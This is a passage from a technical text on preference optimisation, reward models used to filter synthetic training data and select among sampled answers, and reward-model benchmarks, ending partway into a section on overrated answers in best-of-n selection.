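Nvidia ran three rounds of RPO after DPO. The share of IFEval prompts on which the model followed every instruction rose from 61.7% to 79.9%, and accuracy on school mathematics rose from 88.5% to 92.3%. DPO had improved each score by less than one point. But RPO also used 300,000 examples instead of 160,000, filtered the chosen answers less strictly, and ran for more rounds, so these figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the new loss.

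Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, compared several margin-aware losses on the same data. One of their own, RDPO, changes the DPO loss to

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\Delta - \frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\,g\right),$$

where a smaller $\beta_1$ expresses more trust in the ratings. They derive it by adding the ratings to the reward in the usual reinforcement learning objective and then repeating the steps that lead to DPO. In their main experiments $\beta$ and $\beta_1$ were both 0.1, so the loss subtracts the full rating gap. At the start of training, a pair with a gap of 3.0 has a loss of 3.05 and a pair with a gap of 0.1 has a loss of 0.74. The policy must separate the first pair much further to reach the same loss.

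A second method, ML-RDPO, keeps the DPO loss and adds a penalty proportional to $(g - \Delta)^2$. The developer can leave out the penalty when a pair has no ratings. ML-RDPO still beat DPO in a test where only half the pairs had ratings.

Viano and colleagues prove that accurate ratings can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. The guarantees for methods that use only preference labels get exponentially worse as the range of rewards widens, because large reward gaps produce nearly the same labels. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, people prefer the better answer 99.3% of the time if the gap is 5 and 99.8% if it is 6, so telling these gaps apart takes a great many labels but only one accurate rating.

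They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested each on two benchmarks. RDPO came first in three of the six comparisons, ML-RDPO in two and Nvidia's RPO in one. The ratings came from GPT-4, but the losses also work with ratings from a conventional reward model.

Using the margin also makes training vulnerable to errors in the margin's size. When Viano and colleagues swapped the two ratings in up to 30% of pairs, RDPO deteriorated quickly at $\beta_1 = 1/40$ but hardly at all at $\beta_1 = 1/10$, which gives the margin less weight. A developer who is unsure of the reward model can therefore still use its margins by giving them a low weight.

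### Pairs without a separate reward model

A model trained with DPO has an implicit reward that can label new pairs. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) sampled 16 answers to each prompt from such a model, scored each answer with the implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. They then ran DPO again on a mixture of these pairs and some of the original ones.

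Two rounds raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 12.7% to 20.7% for one model and from 18.2% to 27.6% for another. The method needed a length correction because the implicit reward strongly favoured long answers. Without the correction or the original pairs, the first model reached only 13.3% after one round. The gains stopped after about three rounds.

Chen and colleagues checked 500 of their pairs against GPT-4o's preferences. The implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of them, compared with 62.4% for a conventional reward model trained on the same data and 65.6% for one trained on 555,000 preferences. The test probably favours the implicit reward, because it had helped select the dataset the pairs came from, so the pairs consisted of answers whose implicit rewards differed widely. Even on this test, about 30% of its labels disagreed with GPT-4o's, yet training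 on pairs like these improved the model.

Delta learning doesn't use scores. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) pair an answer from a weak model with one from an even weaker model, and always label the weak model's answer as chosen. They argue that a strong model can learn from the difference between the two, even if it could write a better answer than either.

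They first tested this on a feature they could count. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Fine-tuning it on answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. But training it with DPO to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two raised the average to 81.1, and the model made nearly every word a heading. Reversing the labels reduced the average to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged at 6.1.

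Geng and colleagues then rebuilt the preference data for the 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3. The original recipe used answers from models as large as 72 billion parameters and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o ratings. Geng and colleagues instead used answers from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model as chosen and answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter version as rejected. The resulting model matched Tülu 3's average performance on 11 benchmarks, and generating the answers took about 6% of the original compute. The Olmo 3 pairs that contrast a stronger model's answer with a weaker one's follow the same principle.

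The principle failed in Huang and Goyal's experiment, where always choosing the stronger model's answer gave the worst results. Their two models came from different companies and had different writing styles, whereas the two Qwen models belong to one family. Models from the same family may differ mostly in ability, so the policy would have fewer irrelevant habits to learn. No experiment described here tests this explanation directly.

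### How precise does the reward model need to be?

Delta learning and implicit rewards work even though they often mislabel individual pairs. A simple calculation suggests why. At the start of training, every pair has the same weight in the DPO loss, so each wrong label cancels one right label if the pairs are otherwise similar. If a fraction $a$ of labels are right and the errors are random, the average gradient in the right direction is $2a - 1$ times what perfect labels would give. Labels that are 70% accurate therefore give 40% of that gradient, and a developer can partly compensate by using more pairs.

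By the same calculation, Nvidia's reward model would keep 74% of the push on hard chat examples and its LLM judge only 8%. Precision therefore matters most when the two answers are close in quality, as they often are when both come from the same strong model. A developer can avoid much of the problem by pairing answers that are further apart in quality. In Xiao's table, the answer two SDs above the mean worked about as well as the highest-scoring one, which suggests that the reward model doesn't need to identify the best answer. Mistakes about the top answer matter more in best-of-n, because the user sees whichever answer the reward model ranks first.

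Errors in the same direction don't cancel out across thousands of pairs. If a reward model slightly favours answers with more headings, the chosen answers will have more headings on average than the rejected ones. DPO can greatly exaggerate such a difference. In Geng's experiment, no answer in the training data had more than three headings, but the model learned to write 81.

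## How well does a reward model filter synthetic data?

A reward model used as a filter discards every example in a dataset that scores below a threshold. It can therefore remove bad prompts as well as bad answers, whereas choosing among several answers to one prompt always keeps one of them. But the same threshold applies to every prompt, and Bradley-Terry scores aren't necessarily comparable across prompts.

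### Discarding bad text or labelling it

Developers can keep text that scores badly and label it as bad. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained small language models from scratch on text they had scored automatically. In one version, they discarded documents with low average scores and made extra passes over the rest. In another, called conditional training, they kept everything and put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line of code, based on its score. To get good text from the finished model, they started its output with the "good" marker.

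The experiments compared labelling with filtering on toxic language, personal information and badly formatted Python code. On all three, labelling had the best or joint-best trade-off between avoiding unwanted text and keeping general ability. It reduced unwanted text by up to a factor of ten. One likely reason is that a toxic web page still contains grammar and facts that a model can learn if the page stays in the data. The comparison may favour labelling, though, because the labels applied to single sentences while the filter removed whole documents.

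Filtering is easier to justify for synthetic data, because the developer can generate more examples to replace the discarded ones.

The scores in Korbak's experiment came from a toxicity classifier, a detector of personal information and a code style checker. These tools each check for the same faults in every document, so one threshold can work for a whole dataset. A single threshold is harder to apply to scores from a reward model trained on preferences.

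### One threshold for many prompts

Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 condolence letters and 10,000 proofs of equal quality. The reward model's scores for each type are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, but the average score is 0 for letters and 1 for proofs. If the developer keeps everything that scores above 1.5, about 3,090 proofs and 670 letters remain, and the share of proofs in the data rises from 50% to 82%.

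The developer could instead set a quota for each type, such as the top 20% of letters and the top 20% of proofs. This preserves the mixture, but it assumes that both types contain the same share of good examples. If the generator writes good letters and bad proofs, the quota will keep bad proofs.

Some tools correct the mixture after filtering. CuratorKIT, an open-source library by Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), accepts target proportions such as 40% legal, 30% medical and 30% general text. It removes examples from categories that exceed their share and warns the developer about categories that fall short. It can't restore examples that a filter has already discarded. In the example above, equal proportions would mean discarding another 2,400 proofs to match the 670 letters, so it is better to set a threshold for each category when filtering.

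Another remedy is to compare each answer with a baseline answer to the same prompt. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) did this for *Magpie*, a dataset of synthetic instructions and answers. They gave Llama 3 chat models only the marker that opens a user's turn. The models then wrote plausible user requests and answered them. Xu and colleagues scored each answer with a reward model and subtracted the score of a base model's answer to the same request. The subtraction cancels any offset shared by all answers to a prompt, as in the Bradley-Terry loss.

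Magpie generated 4 million examples and selected 300,000. A model trained on filtered data did better on AlpacaEval 2 than one trained on the same amount of unfiltered data. But the selection also used other criteria, such as instruction quality and answer length, so the improvement can't be attributed to the reward model alone.

A developer can also use a grader whose scores are meant to have a fixed meaning, such as the rating-based reward model Nvidia built for Nemotron-4 340B or an LLM judge with a written scale.

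### Filtering prompts as well as answers

Synthetic prompts can have flaws that no answer can fix, as in a request to sum a column of country names. A filter can remove such prompts along with their answers.

Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026), in *FineInstructions*, filtered prompts and answers together. They turned about 18 million real user queries into templates with blanks, matched the templates to web documents, filled in the blanks and extracted answers from the documents. This produced over a billion examples. They kept the examples that an LLM judge with 3.8 billion parameters rated at least 4 on a scale of 1 to 5. The judge also removed badly filled templates and answers that the document didn't support.

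Patel and colleagues trained models with and without this filter and reported that it improved performance overall, especially on AlpacaEval. That benchmark also relies on an LLM judge, so part of the gain may come from preferences that the two judges share.

A low score can mean that a prompt is bad or just difficult, so a filter can remove hard prompts, as in the ReST translation experiments. In FineInstructions, long templates with many blanks were harder to fill in correctly, so the filter probably removed a larger share of complex requests than of simple ones.

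### A worked example: questions about databases

*FALCON* (Lee, Rumsey and colleagues, 2026) introduces a filter for data used to train models to turn questions into database queries. A language model writes a query in SQL, the standard database language, and then a question that the query should answer. The filter has to catch mismatched pairs, such as a question about the average salary paired with a query for the highest salary.

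Lee and colleagues trained the filter on more than 9,000 examples based on human-written questions and queries. They had a small model write new questions for the queries and deliberately damaged half the examples. They gave each example a score from 0 to 1, with 40% based on how similar in meaning the new question is to the human-written one and 60% on whether it mentions the right tables, columns and values.

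In one example, the human-written question concerns the film *Love Will Tear Us Apart*, but the generated question mentions *The Matrix* instead. The similarity in meaning is fairly high, at 0.67. The other component is 0.49, because it is multiplied by 0.7 for omitting the right title and by 0.7 again for naming a wrong one. The weighted average of the two is 0.56, and a 10% penalty for the deliberate damage lowers it to 0.51.

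A small network learns to predict this score for new pairs, and the filter keeps pairs with a predicted score of at least 0.6. The network, which Lee and colleagues call a reward model, is closer to a learned verifier because it predicts a measure of correctness and isn't trained on preferences. A single threshold is reasonable for the same reason.

The test used 181 pairs that people had labelled, 84% of which matched. The filter kept 92.8% of the matching pairs (its recall) and rejected 71.4% of the others (its specificity). Its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of kept pairs that matched, was 94%.

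Lee and colleagues say that this reduced the share of bad pairs from 16% to 4%. Their own figures imply a higher number. If a fraction $b$ of the examples is bad, and the filter has recall $r$ and specificity $s$, the fraction of bad examples among those it keeps is

$$\frac{b(1-s)}{b(1-s) + (1-b)r}.$$

With the rounded values of 16%, 93% and 71%, this gives 5.6%. The exact percentages fit a test set of 153 good and 28 bad pairs, of which the filter kept 142 good and 8 bad, so 5.3% of the 150 kept pairs were bad. Dividing 8 by the original 181 pairs gives 4.4%, which may be where the 4% came from.

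The F1 score is also less impressive than it sounds. Most of the 181 pairs were good, so keeping all of them would give an F1 of 91.6%.

| Filter | Good pairs kept, out of 153 | Bad pairs kept, out of 28 | Bad share of the kept pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 153 | 28 | 15.5% |
| FALCON's trained filter | 142 | 8 | 5.3% |
| A 70-billion-parameter Llama model as judge | 146 | 20 | 12.0% |
| A 70-billion-parameter Llama model that must reproduce the query | 15 | 2 | 11.8% |
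| The small generator, after fine-tuning, must reproduce the query | 6 | 0 | 0% |

The last two filters discard a pair if a model can't produce the same query from the question in three attempts. They discarded more than 90% of the good pairs. The data kept by the filter with the larger model was hardly cleaner than what the Llama judge kept.

FALCON's filter is clearly the best of these, but the test contained only 28 bad pairs, so the 95% confidence interval for its specificity runs from about 53% to 85%. Lee and colleagues also report each filter at its best threshold, which may inflate the results if they chose the threshold on the same pairs. Agreement with human labels also doesn't establish that a model trained on the filtered data will do better.

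A filter's value also depends on the share of bad examples in the data, so the next table applies FALCON's recall and specificity to datasets with different shares.

| Bad examples before filtering | Bad examples after filtering | Good examples among those discarded |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.5% | 9% |
| 16% | 5.5% | 35% |
| 2% | 0.6% | 83% |

If half the examples are bad, the filter removes many errors but leaves the data much worse than FALCON's. If only 2% are bad, most of the examples it discards are good. These figures assume that recall and specificity stay the same, but they may change because a stronger generator's mistakes are often harder to spot.

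### Errors that a preference score misses

A grader that never sees a contract is unlikely to notice when a clear, polite and relevant answer about it invents a clause. *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a check against the source adds to a quality score.

Researchers had three Qwen3 models write questions and answers about passages from contracts, biomedical abstracts and Wikipedia, then inserted errors into about a fifth of the examples. They stored each example's source passage so that a hallucination check could compare the answer's claims with it. A separate quality check scored the question and answer without the passage. The researchers call this quality check a reward gate, but it is an LLM judge that follows a preference rubric. The table shows the share of examples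 that each check rejected.

| Size of the generator | Only the hallucination check | Only the quality check | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 7.3% | 32.3% | 18.4% | 42.0% |
| 4 billion | 6.5% | 38.6% | 21.6% | 33.3% |
| 8 billion | 8.5% | 36.6% | 17.8% | 37.1% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the quality and hallucination checks reject largely different examples and that a developer needs both. Only about 30% of the examples that failed at least one check failed both, but much of this difference arises because the quality check rejected about twice as many examples. The quality check rejected 68% to 77% of the examples that failed the hallucination check, only moderately more than the 51% to 60% it rejected overall. The hallucination check caught a further 6.5% to 8.5% of all the data, which the quality check alone would have let through.

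The quality check did even worse on FaithDial, a benchmark of 3,507 examples labeled for whether the answer is faithful to its source. It passed only 14% to 45% of the faithful answers, depending on the size of the judge, so a developer who used it to remove hallucinations would also remove most of the good data.

The two larger judges did slightly better with the stored original passage than with a relevant passage retrieved afterwards. The largest judge's F1 score was 0.614 with the original and 0.590 with the retrieved passage. The smallest judge did slightly better with the retrieved passage.

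Better filtering had only a small effect on the models trained on the data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on each dataset and measured ROUGE-L, the overlap in wording between its answers and reference answers.

| Size of the generator | Unfiltered data | Data that passed both checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 0.523 | 0.539 |
| 4 billion | 0.558 | 0.561 |
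| 8 billion | 0.573 | 0.576 |

Replacing the smallest generator with the largest raised the score by 0.051 without any filtering. The two checks raised it by 0.016 for the smallest generator and 0.003 for the others, which may be noise. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the larger generators' data was already good enough that filtering made little difference. All the models belong to the Qwen3 family, and word overlap is a crude measure of quality, so other models or tests might show a larger benefit.

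They also tried repairing rejected examples by diagnosing each failure, changing the generation settings (for instance, lowering the temperature), and generating again. With the largest generator, 73% of the rejected examples passed the checks after repair, compared with 35% after simply retrying. But a model trained on data that included repaired examples scored 0.559, worse than the 0.573 for a model trained on unfiltered data.

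### When strict filtering adds little

Even a reliable filter can make almost no difference. In *Beyond Length Scaling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a generative reward model on synthetic assessments, each of which compares two answers and names the better one. They trained one version on 9,000 assessments whose verdicts matched the known labels, and another on 9,000 unfiltered assessments. The first scored 70.1% and the second 69.8%.

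The filter had little to remove because 87% to 90% of the synthetic verdicts were already correct. Zhang and colleagues left the data unfiltered to save computation. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that the unfiltered data gave better results, so it isn't clear whether filtering helped or hurt.

Much worse data can also be harmless if reinforcement learning follows. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) inserted realistic errors into solutions to school mathematics problems and fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on them. They created 361 datasets by varying the type and position of the errors and the share of damaged solutions. They counted a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right.

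After fine-tuning alone, the model solved 43.6% of the problems when trained on clean data and an average of 13.8% when every solution was damaged. Misra and colleagues then trained each fine-tuned model with GRPO, using correct final answers as the reward. Accuracy rose to about 60% at every level of damage, and the model fine-tuned on the worst dataset scored only 1.8 points below the one fine-tuned on clean data.

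Fine-tuning was still useful, since GRPO reached only 35% without it. But eight short examples with wrong sums were enough to raise this to 69%, compared with 61% after fine-tuning on the full set of correct solutions. Misra and colleagues think fine-tuning mainly taught the model how to lay out a solution, and reinforcement learning taught it to reason.

These results suggest that developers may not need to check every step of synthetic reasoning if a later training stage rewards correct answers. This is plausible for mathematics and code, but the evidence comes from one small model and one easy set of problems. The recovery also depended on a verifier, so it may not extend to tasks such as writing condolence letters, where there is no answer key to use in correcting a model trained on tactless examples.

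The same experiment supports filtering when fine-tuning is the last stage. Examples with wrong reasoning but a right final answer did the least damage, and examples with correct reasoning but a wrong final answer did the most, so a simple check of final answers would remove the most harmful examples. This pattern is partly due to the test, which scores only final answers and so wouldn't detect a model that had learned to reason badly.

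### When a filter is worth its cost

If a filter keeps a fraction $a$ of the examples, the developer has to generate and score $1/a$ examples for each one it keeps. That is about 1.2 examples for FALCON's filter and between 2.4 and 3 for Bhattacharjee's two checks together. Lee and colleagues estimate that 5,500 finished examples cost about $20 in rented computing power, and their small trained filter adds almost nothing to this. But scoring with an LLM judge larger than the generator can cost more than generating the data.

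A developer who can afford a large judge should therefore first consider a better generator. Filtering makes more sense when that isn't possible, for example when a company has to use a small local model because it can't send its private database structure to an outside provider. Weak generators also make more mistakes, so a filter has more to remove.

How well a reward model filters also depends on the type of mistake. If answers must be faithful to a source, checking them against that source helps more than raising the threshold on a general quality score. Even a strict filter may leave some of the generator's traits in the data if it scores examples one at a time.

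As with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the most direct test is to train one model on the filtered data and another on a random sample of the same size. Results from small fine-tuning runs can vary by as much as the effects reported here, so the developer should repeat both runs several times before filtering the whole dataset.

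## How can one tell whether a reward model will select well?

Best-of-n and rejection-sampling fine-tuning depend on which answer the reward model ranks first. Developers usually measure pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score, but a model with high pairwise accuracy can still choose poorly from larger groups of answers.

Suppose a reward model's scores for correct and incorrect answers follow normal distributions with the same spread, and a correct answer outscores an incorrect one 90% of the time. If only one answer in a group of four is correct, the reward model ranks it first 78% of the time. If only one answer in a group of 16 is correct, the reward model ranks it first 53% of the time, because each additional incorrect answer might outscore it.

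Pairwise accuracy also depends on how hard the pairs are. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives three answers to a question about Schrödinger's cat. The first correctly says the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, and a reward model scored it 4.48. The second wrongly replaces "superposition" with "entanglement" and scored 4.47. The third repeats the error in a longer sentence and scored 4.66, so best-of-3 would return it.

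Earlier benchmarks often paired a strong model's answer with a weak model's, so a reward model could do well by recognising the strong model's style. Liu and colleagues instead had GPT-4o write nearly all the answers, right and wrong, in short, long and formatted versions. The reward model with the highest average accuracy chose correctly 89.0% of the time when the right answer had the more elaborate style, 74.7% when the styles matched, and 46.6%, worse than chance, when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style.

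### RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues' RewardBench 2 comes closer to what selection requires. In five of its six domains, the reward model must score one right answer above three wrong ones, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The table shows the results of the top reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B.

| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the rejected answers | Top model's score |
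|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | They contain factual errors | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | They break an instruction that code can check | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | They reach the wrong result | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | They comply where they should refuse | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different question | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | They are wrong, but several other answers are right | 81.2 |

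About 70% of the prompts are real user queries that earlier benchmarks hadn't used. The answers come mostly from a pool of 20 models. For factuality, some wrong answers contain natural errors, which a model made by itself, and others contain planted errors, which it was told to make. The natural errors were harder for reward models to detect. A reward model used for best-of-n has to catch natural errors, so a benchmark with only planted ones would be too easy.

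The Ties domain has prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Every right answer must outscore every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers must be larger than the gaps among the right answers. Suppose "red" scores 3.0, "green" 2.6 and "brown" 1.9. The reward model passes, because green outscores brown by 0.7 and red outscores green by only 0.4. If green scored 2.0, the order would still be correct, but the reward model would fail because red would outscore green by 1.0 and green would outscore brown by only 0.1.

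Failing that second test does little harm in best-of-n, where the user gets a right answer either way. It matters more in reinforcement learning, which would push the policy to answer "red" every time, and in DPO, where "green" could become a rejected answer.

### The same reward models in best-of-16 and PPO

Malik and colleagues tested whether benchmark scores predict how well a reward model selects answers. They took prompts from seven benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, reasoning, factual knowledge and instruction following, and sampled 16 answers to each prompt from Tülu 3 8B SFT, which has had supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. They then had 113 reward models choose among the same answers. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with their average selection results.

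Factuality was the most predictive domain, and mathematics was especially predictive of results on mathematics and coding. A developer who needs a selector for mathematics should therefore check the mathematics score as well as the average. A reward model built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 scored 71.6 on mathematics, while one built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 69.9 despite having a better average.

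The second experiment used PPO to train the same Tülu model against each of 17 reward models, and measured average performance on nine tasks. The model started at 54.1, and the version of Tülu trained with DPO scored 60.3. Nine of the reward models matched the policy in both model family and training prompts. Their benchmark scores were between 49.8 and 68.5, but the policies they produced all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. Similarly, in an earlier comparison by Ivison's team, a better reward model helped best-of-16 much more than PPO.

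Performance dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different starting model or was trained on different prompts. The table shows six of the 17. The two right-hand columns average different sets of tasks, so their scores can be compared only within each column.

| Starting point of the reward model | Its training data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork and Tülu | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
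| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Skywork and Tülu | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Skywork only | 67.1 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 55.5 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu, with reversed labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The Llama-based reward model in the first row was the best of the 17 at selection, but PPO against it improved the policy by only 0.4 points. A downloaded reward model that works well for best-of-n can therefore fail in reinforcement learning. For PPO, Malik and colleagues recommend training one's own model with the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the finished reward model.

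This reward model probably didn't misjudge the policy's answers from the start, because the best-of-16 answers came from the same Tülu model that PPO began with, and it ranked them better than any of the other reward models did. It may have misjudged the new kinds of answers that PPO produced later, or its scores may have given PPO a poor signal even where it ranked answers correctly. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

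The correlation of 0.87 probably overstates how well the benchmark separates good candidates. Three of the 17 reward models in the PPO experiment were deliberately bad. Across all 17, the published scores give a correlation of 0.91 between RewardBench 2 and best-of-16, which falls to 0.65 without those three. For PPO, the correlation falls from 0.72 to −0.72. The negative figure reflects the choice to include five mismatched reward models with high scores, so it isn't a general rule. The best-of-16 correlation of 0.65 is a better guide for a developer choosing among reward models that all work reasonably well.

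Malik and colleagues also deliberately chose a weak policy. Stronger models got so many of the 16 answers right that the choice of reward model mattered less, and results on different tasks were no longer correlated. A high benchmark score may therefore be less useful for predicting how much selection will improve a strong model.

Liu and colleagues ran a smaller best-of-n study with a 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model. Reward models that scored higher on RM-Bench also produced larger gains on one coding and one mathematics benchmark, but Liu and colleagues don't give n or a correlation coefficient for this trend. For PPO, they report a correlation of 0.55 for RM-Bench and 0.21 for the original RewardBench. Both correlations are based on only four reward models, and neither is statistically significant.

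### Why the spread of scores matters less for selection

Selection and reinforcement learning differ partly in how much the gaps between scores matter. Suppose one reward model scores three answers 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Both rank the answers in the same order, so best-of-3 picks the same answer with either. A reinforcement learning update depends on how far each score is from the average, and these distances are 40 times smaller for the second reward model.

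Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this spread by the variance of the scores over answers that the policy is likely to give. They prove that the time reinforcement learning needs to raise the reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$\left(\text{average variance of the scores}\right)^{-1/3}.$$

Dividing every gap between scores by ten divides the variance by 100 and makes this minimum time 4.6 times as long, no matter how accurate the reward model is. Multiplying all the scores by ten would restore the variance, so the researchers first put their reward models on a common scale. A reward model can still have low variance on that scale if it clearly separates good answers from terrible ones but gives nearly equal scores to all the answers the policy produces.

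The experiment used a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters as the policy and a strong reward model as the gold standard. It compared five trained proxy reward models with a sixth, made by squeezing the gold scores closer together without changing their order. The sixth ranked every pair correctly, while the other five ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs sampled from the policy correctly. Yet the gold reward rose more slowly with the sixth than with less accurate proxies. After one pass through the training data, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of the reward model's scores and −0.28 with its accuracy on the policy's own answers. A measure combining variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

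Accuracy still matters in reinforcement learning, because the gold reward levelled off sooner with the proxies and could fall if training continued. In best-of-n, accuracy matters far more than variance. Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n, since picking the maximum uses only the order of the scores. This result doesn't extend to soft best-of-n, fixed thresholds or losses that use the margin between two answers, because they all depend on the size of the gaps between scores.

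The same experiment shows why a developer should measure accuracy on answers from the policy itself.

| Share of prompts with training pairs from the policy | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on answers from an existing dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |

The reward model in the last row would score highest on a benchmark built from the existing dataset, but it would be the worst of the three at ranking this policy's answers.

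### LLM judges as selectors

An LLM judge can agree well with reference scores overall and still choose badly. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 across the whole dataset, but at 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average to leave only the differences between answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from some prompts having higher-scoring answers than others, which doesn't help to choose among four answers to one prompt.

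A more direct measure is recovery, the share of the possible gain over random choice that the selector achieves. If four answers have quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, a random choice averages 0.74 and a perfect one gets 0.90, so a selector that averages 0.82 recovers half the gain. GPT-5 recovered 21.0%. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each set, recovery rose to 67.2% and the overall correlation to 0.82, although GPT-5 was no better at telling the original four apart.

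One cause was that GPT-5 used only about 20 different values on a scale from 0 to 100, so it gave two answers to the same prompt equal scores 67% of the time. On a set of matched pairs, asking it to compare two answers directly cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised recovery from 21% to 61%. But in a stricter best-of-4 test that accounted for the computation needed to compare every pair, comparing answers did worse than scoring them separately. A conventional reward model avoids most ties because it outputs a continuous number.

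Recovery also varied greatly between judges. On a smaller sample of 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 recovered 69%, Claude Sonnet 4 48% and Llama 3.3 70B 19%. Landesberg took the reference scores from an earlier project, so a judge that scores answers similarly to whatever produced them would have an advantage. The answers also came from several model setups, whereas ordinary best-of-n samples one model repeatedly. In a pilot that sampled one model repeatedly, recovery was only 2.2%, though the pilot had 24 prompts.

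None of these tests includes a trained reward model. RewardBench 2 tests both reward models and language-model judges on the same answers, and its best reward model scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Malik and colleagues tried two prompts for each judge, one asking for a rating of each answer and the other for the best of the four, and reported the better result. The reward model's lead therefore already allows for the ties that ratings often produced. Most of the benchmark's questions mix answers from different models, which may be easier to tell apart than samples from one model. In the instruction-following domain, where all four answers come from the same model, the reward model scored 66.3 and Gemini 61.9. This is limited evidence for trained reward models as selectors.

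Generative reward models fall between the two. *C2* (2026) compares two of them, one trained to use written rubrics and one trained without them, by having each select answers from Qwen3-8B. When the number of answers to choose from increased from four to 16, accuracy on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond rose from 43.9% to 47.5% with the rubric model and from 41.4% to 44.4% with the other. The benchmark has 198 questions, so the difference between the models at 16 answers is about six questions.

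### Benchmarks from 2026

Several newer benchmarks compare their rankings of reward models with results in later use, and the findings are mixed. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow the preferences of individual users. Its rank correlation is 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results, while the two rival benchmarks each reach 0.09 for best-of-n. On a measure that gives extra weight to the top of the ranking, it scores 0.92, compared with 0.70 and 0.66 for the rivals. It may therefore help a developer find a good reward model even though it orders the whole list poorly.

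*PRMB* (2026) covers long counselling conversations and also compares its ranking with best-of-n results. It scores the selected replies with BERTScore, which measures similarity to a reference text, but a reply can resemble the reference without being good counselling.

*R-Align* (2026) reports that the accuracy of generative reward models on RewardBench 2 correlated at only 0.38 with the performance of policies trained with them by reinforcement learning. A stricter measure, which also accounts for whether the reward model's written reasoning is sound, correlated at 0.92. The comparison includes reward models that the researchers trained specifically to reason soundly, which may make the stricter measure look better. The finding may matter less for selection, because a right choice made for a wrong reason still gives the user the better answer.

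### Large n and filtering

A good result at n = 16 is weak evidence of a good result at n = 1,000. Suppose one answer in 500 has a flaw that gives it an extremely high score. Such an answer would appear in 3% of groups of 16, so it would barely affect the experiment with 113 reward models. It would appear in 86% of groups of 1,000, and the reward model would select it in nearly all of those. Even without such flaws, the reward model with 90% pairwise accuracy would find the only correct answer among 1,000 just 9% of the time.

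No benchmark described here tests filtering directly. RewardBench 2 compares scores only within a prompt, so it can't detect score offsets between prompts, which distort a filter that uses one threshold for all prompts. Landesberg's overall correlation is misleading for best-of-n but more relevant to filtering, because it includes differences between prompts.

A more relevant test is to sample answers from the policy at the intended n, on prompts where people or a verifier can identify the good answers, and measure recovery. To test a filter, a developer can label a random sample of the dataset and check the examples on both sides of the threshold, separately for each type of prompt. The random-selection control from rejection-sampling fine-tuning then shows whether better selection leads to a better model.

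## Does choosing among samples still lead to reward hacking?

Choosing among samples can still lead to reward hacking. In best-of-n, the user sees the answer that the reward model scores highest, and an answer can score highest because the reward model is wrong about it. This can happen even though best-of-n doesn't change the policy, so the policy can't learn to exploit the reward model. In several experiments, increasing n improved the selected answers at first and then made them worse.

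### Why the winning score is too high

An answer's proxy reward is its gold reward plus an error. Even if the errors average zero across all answers, the selected answer is overrated on average, because overrated answers are more likely to be selected. Auctions have the same problem, since the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

As mentioned earlier, half of the apparent gain is noise if the gold reward and the error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. Gao and colleagues show that, for normal errors in general, the real share of the gain is

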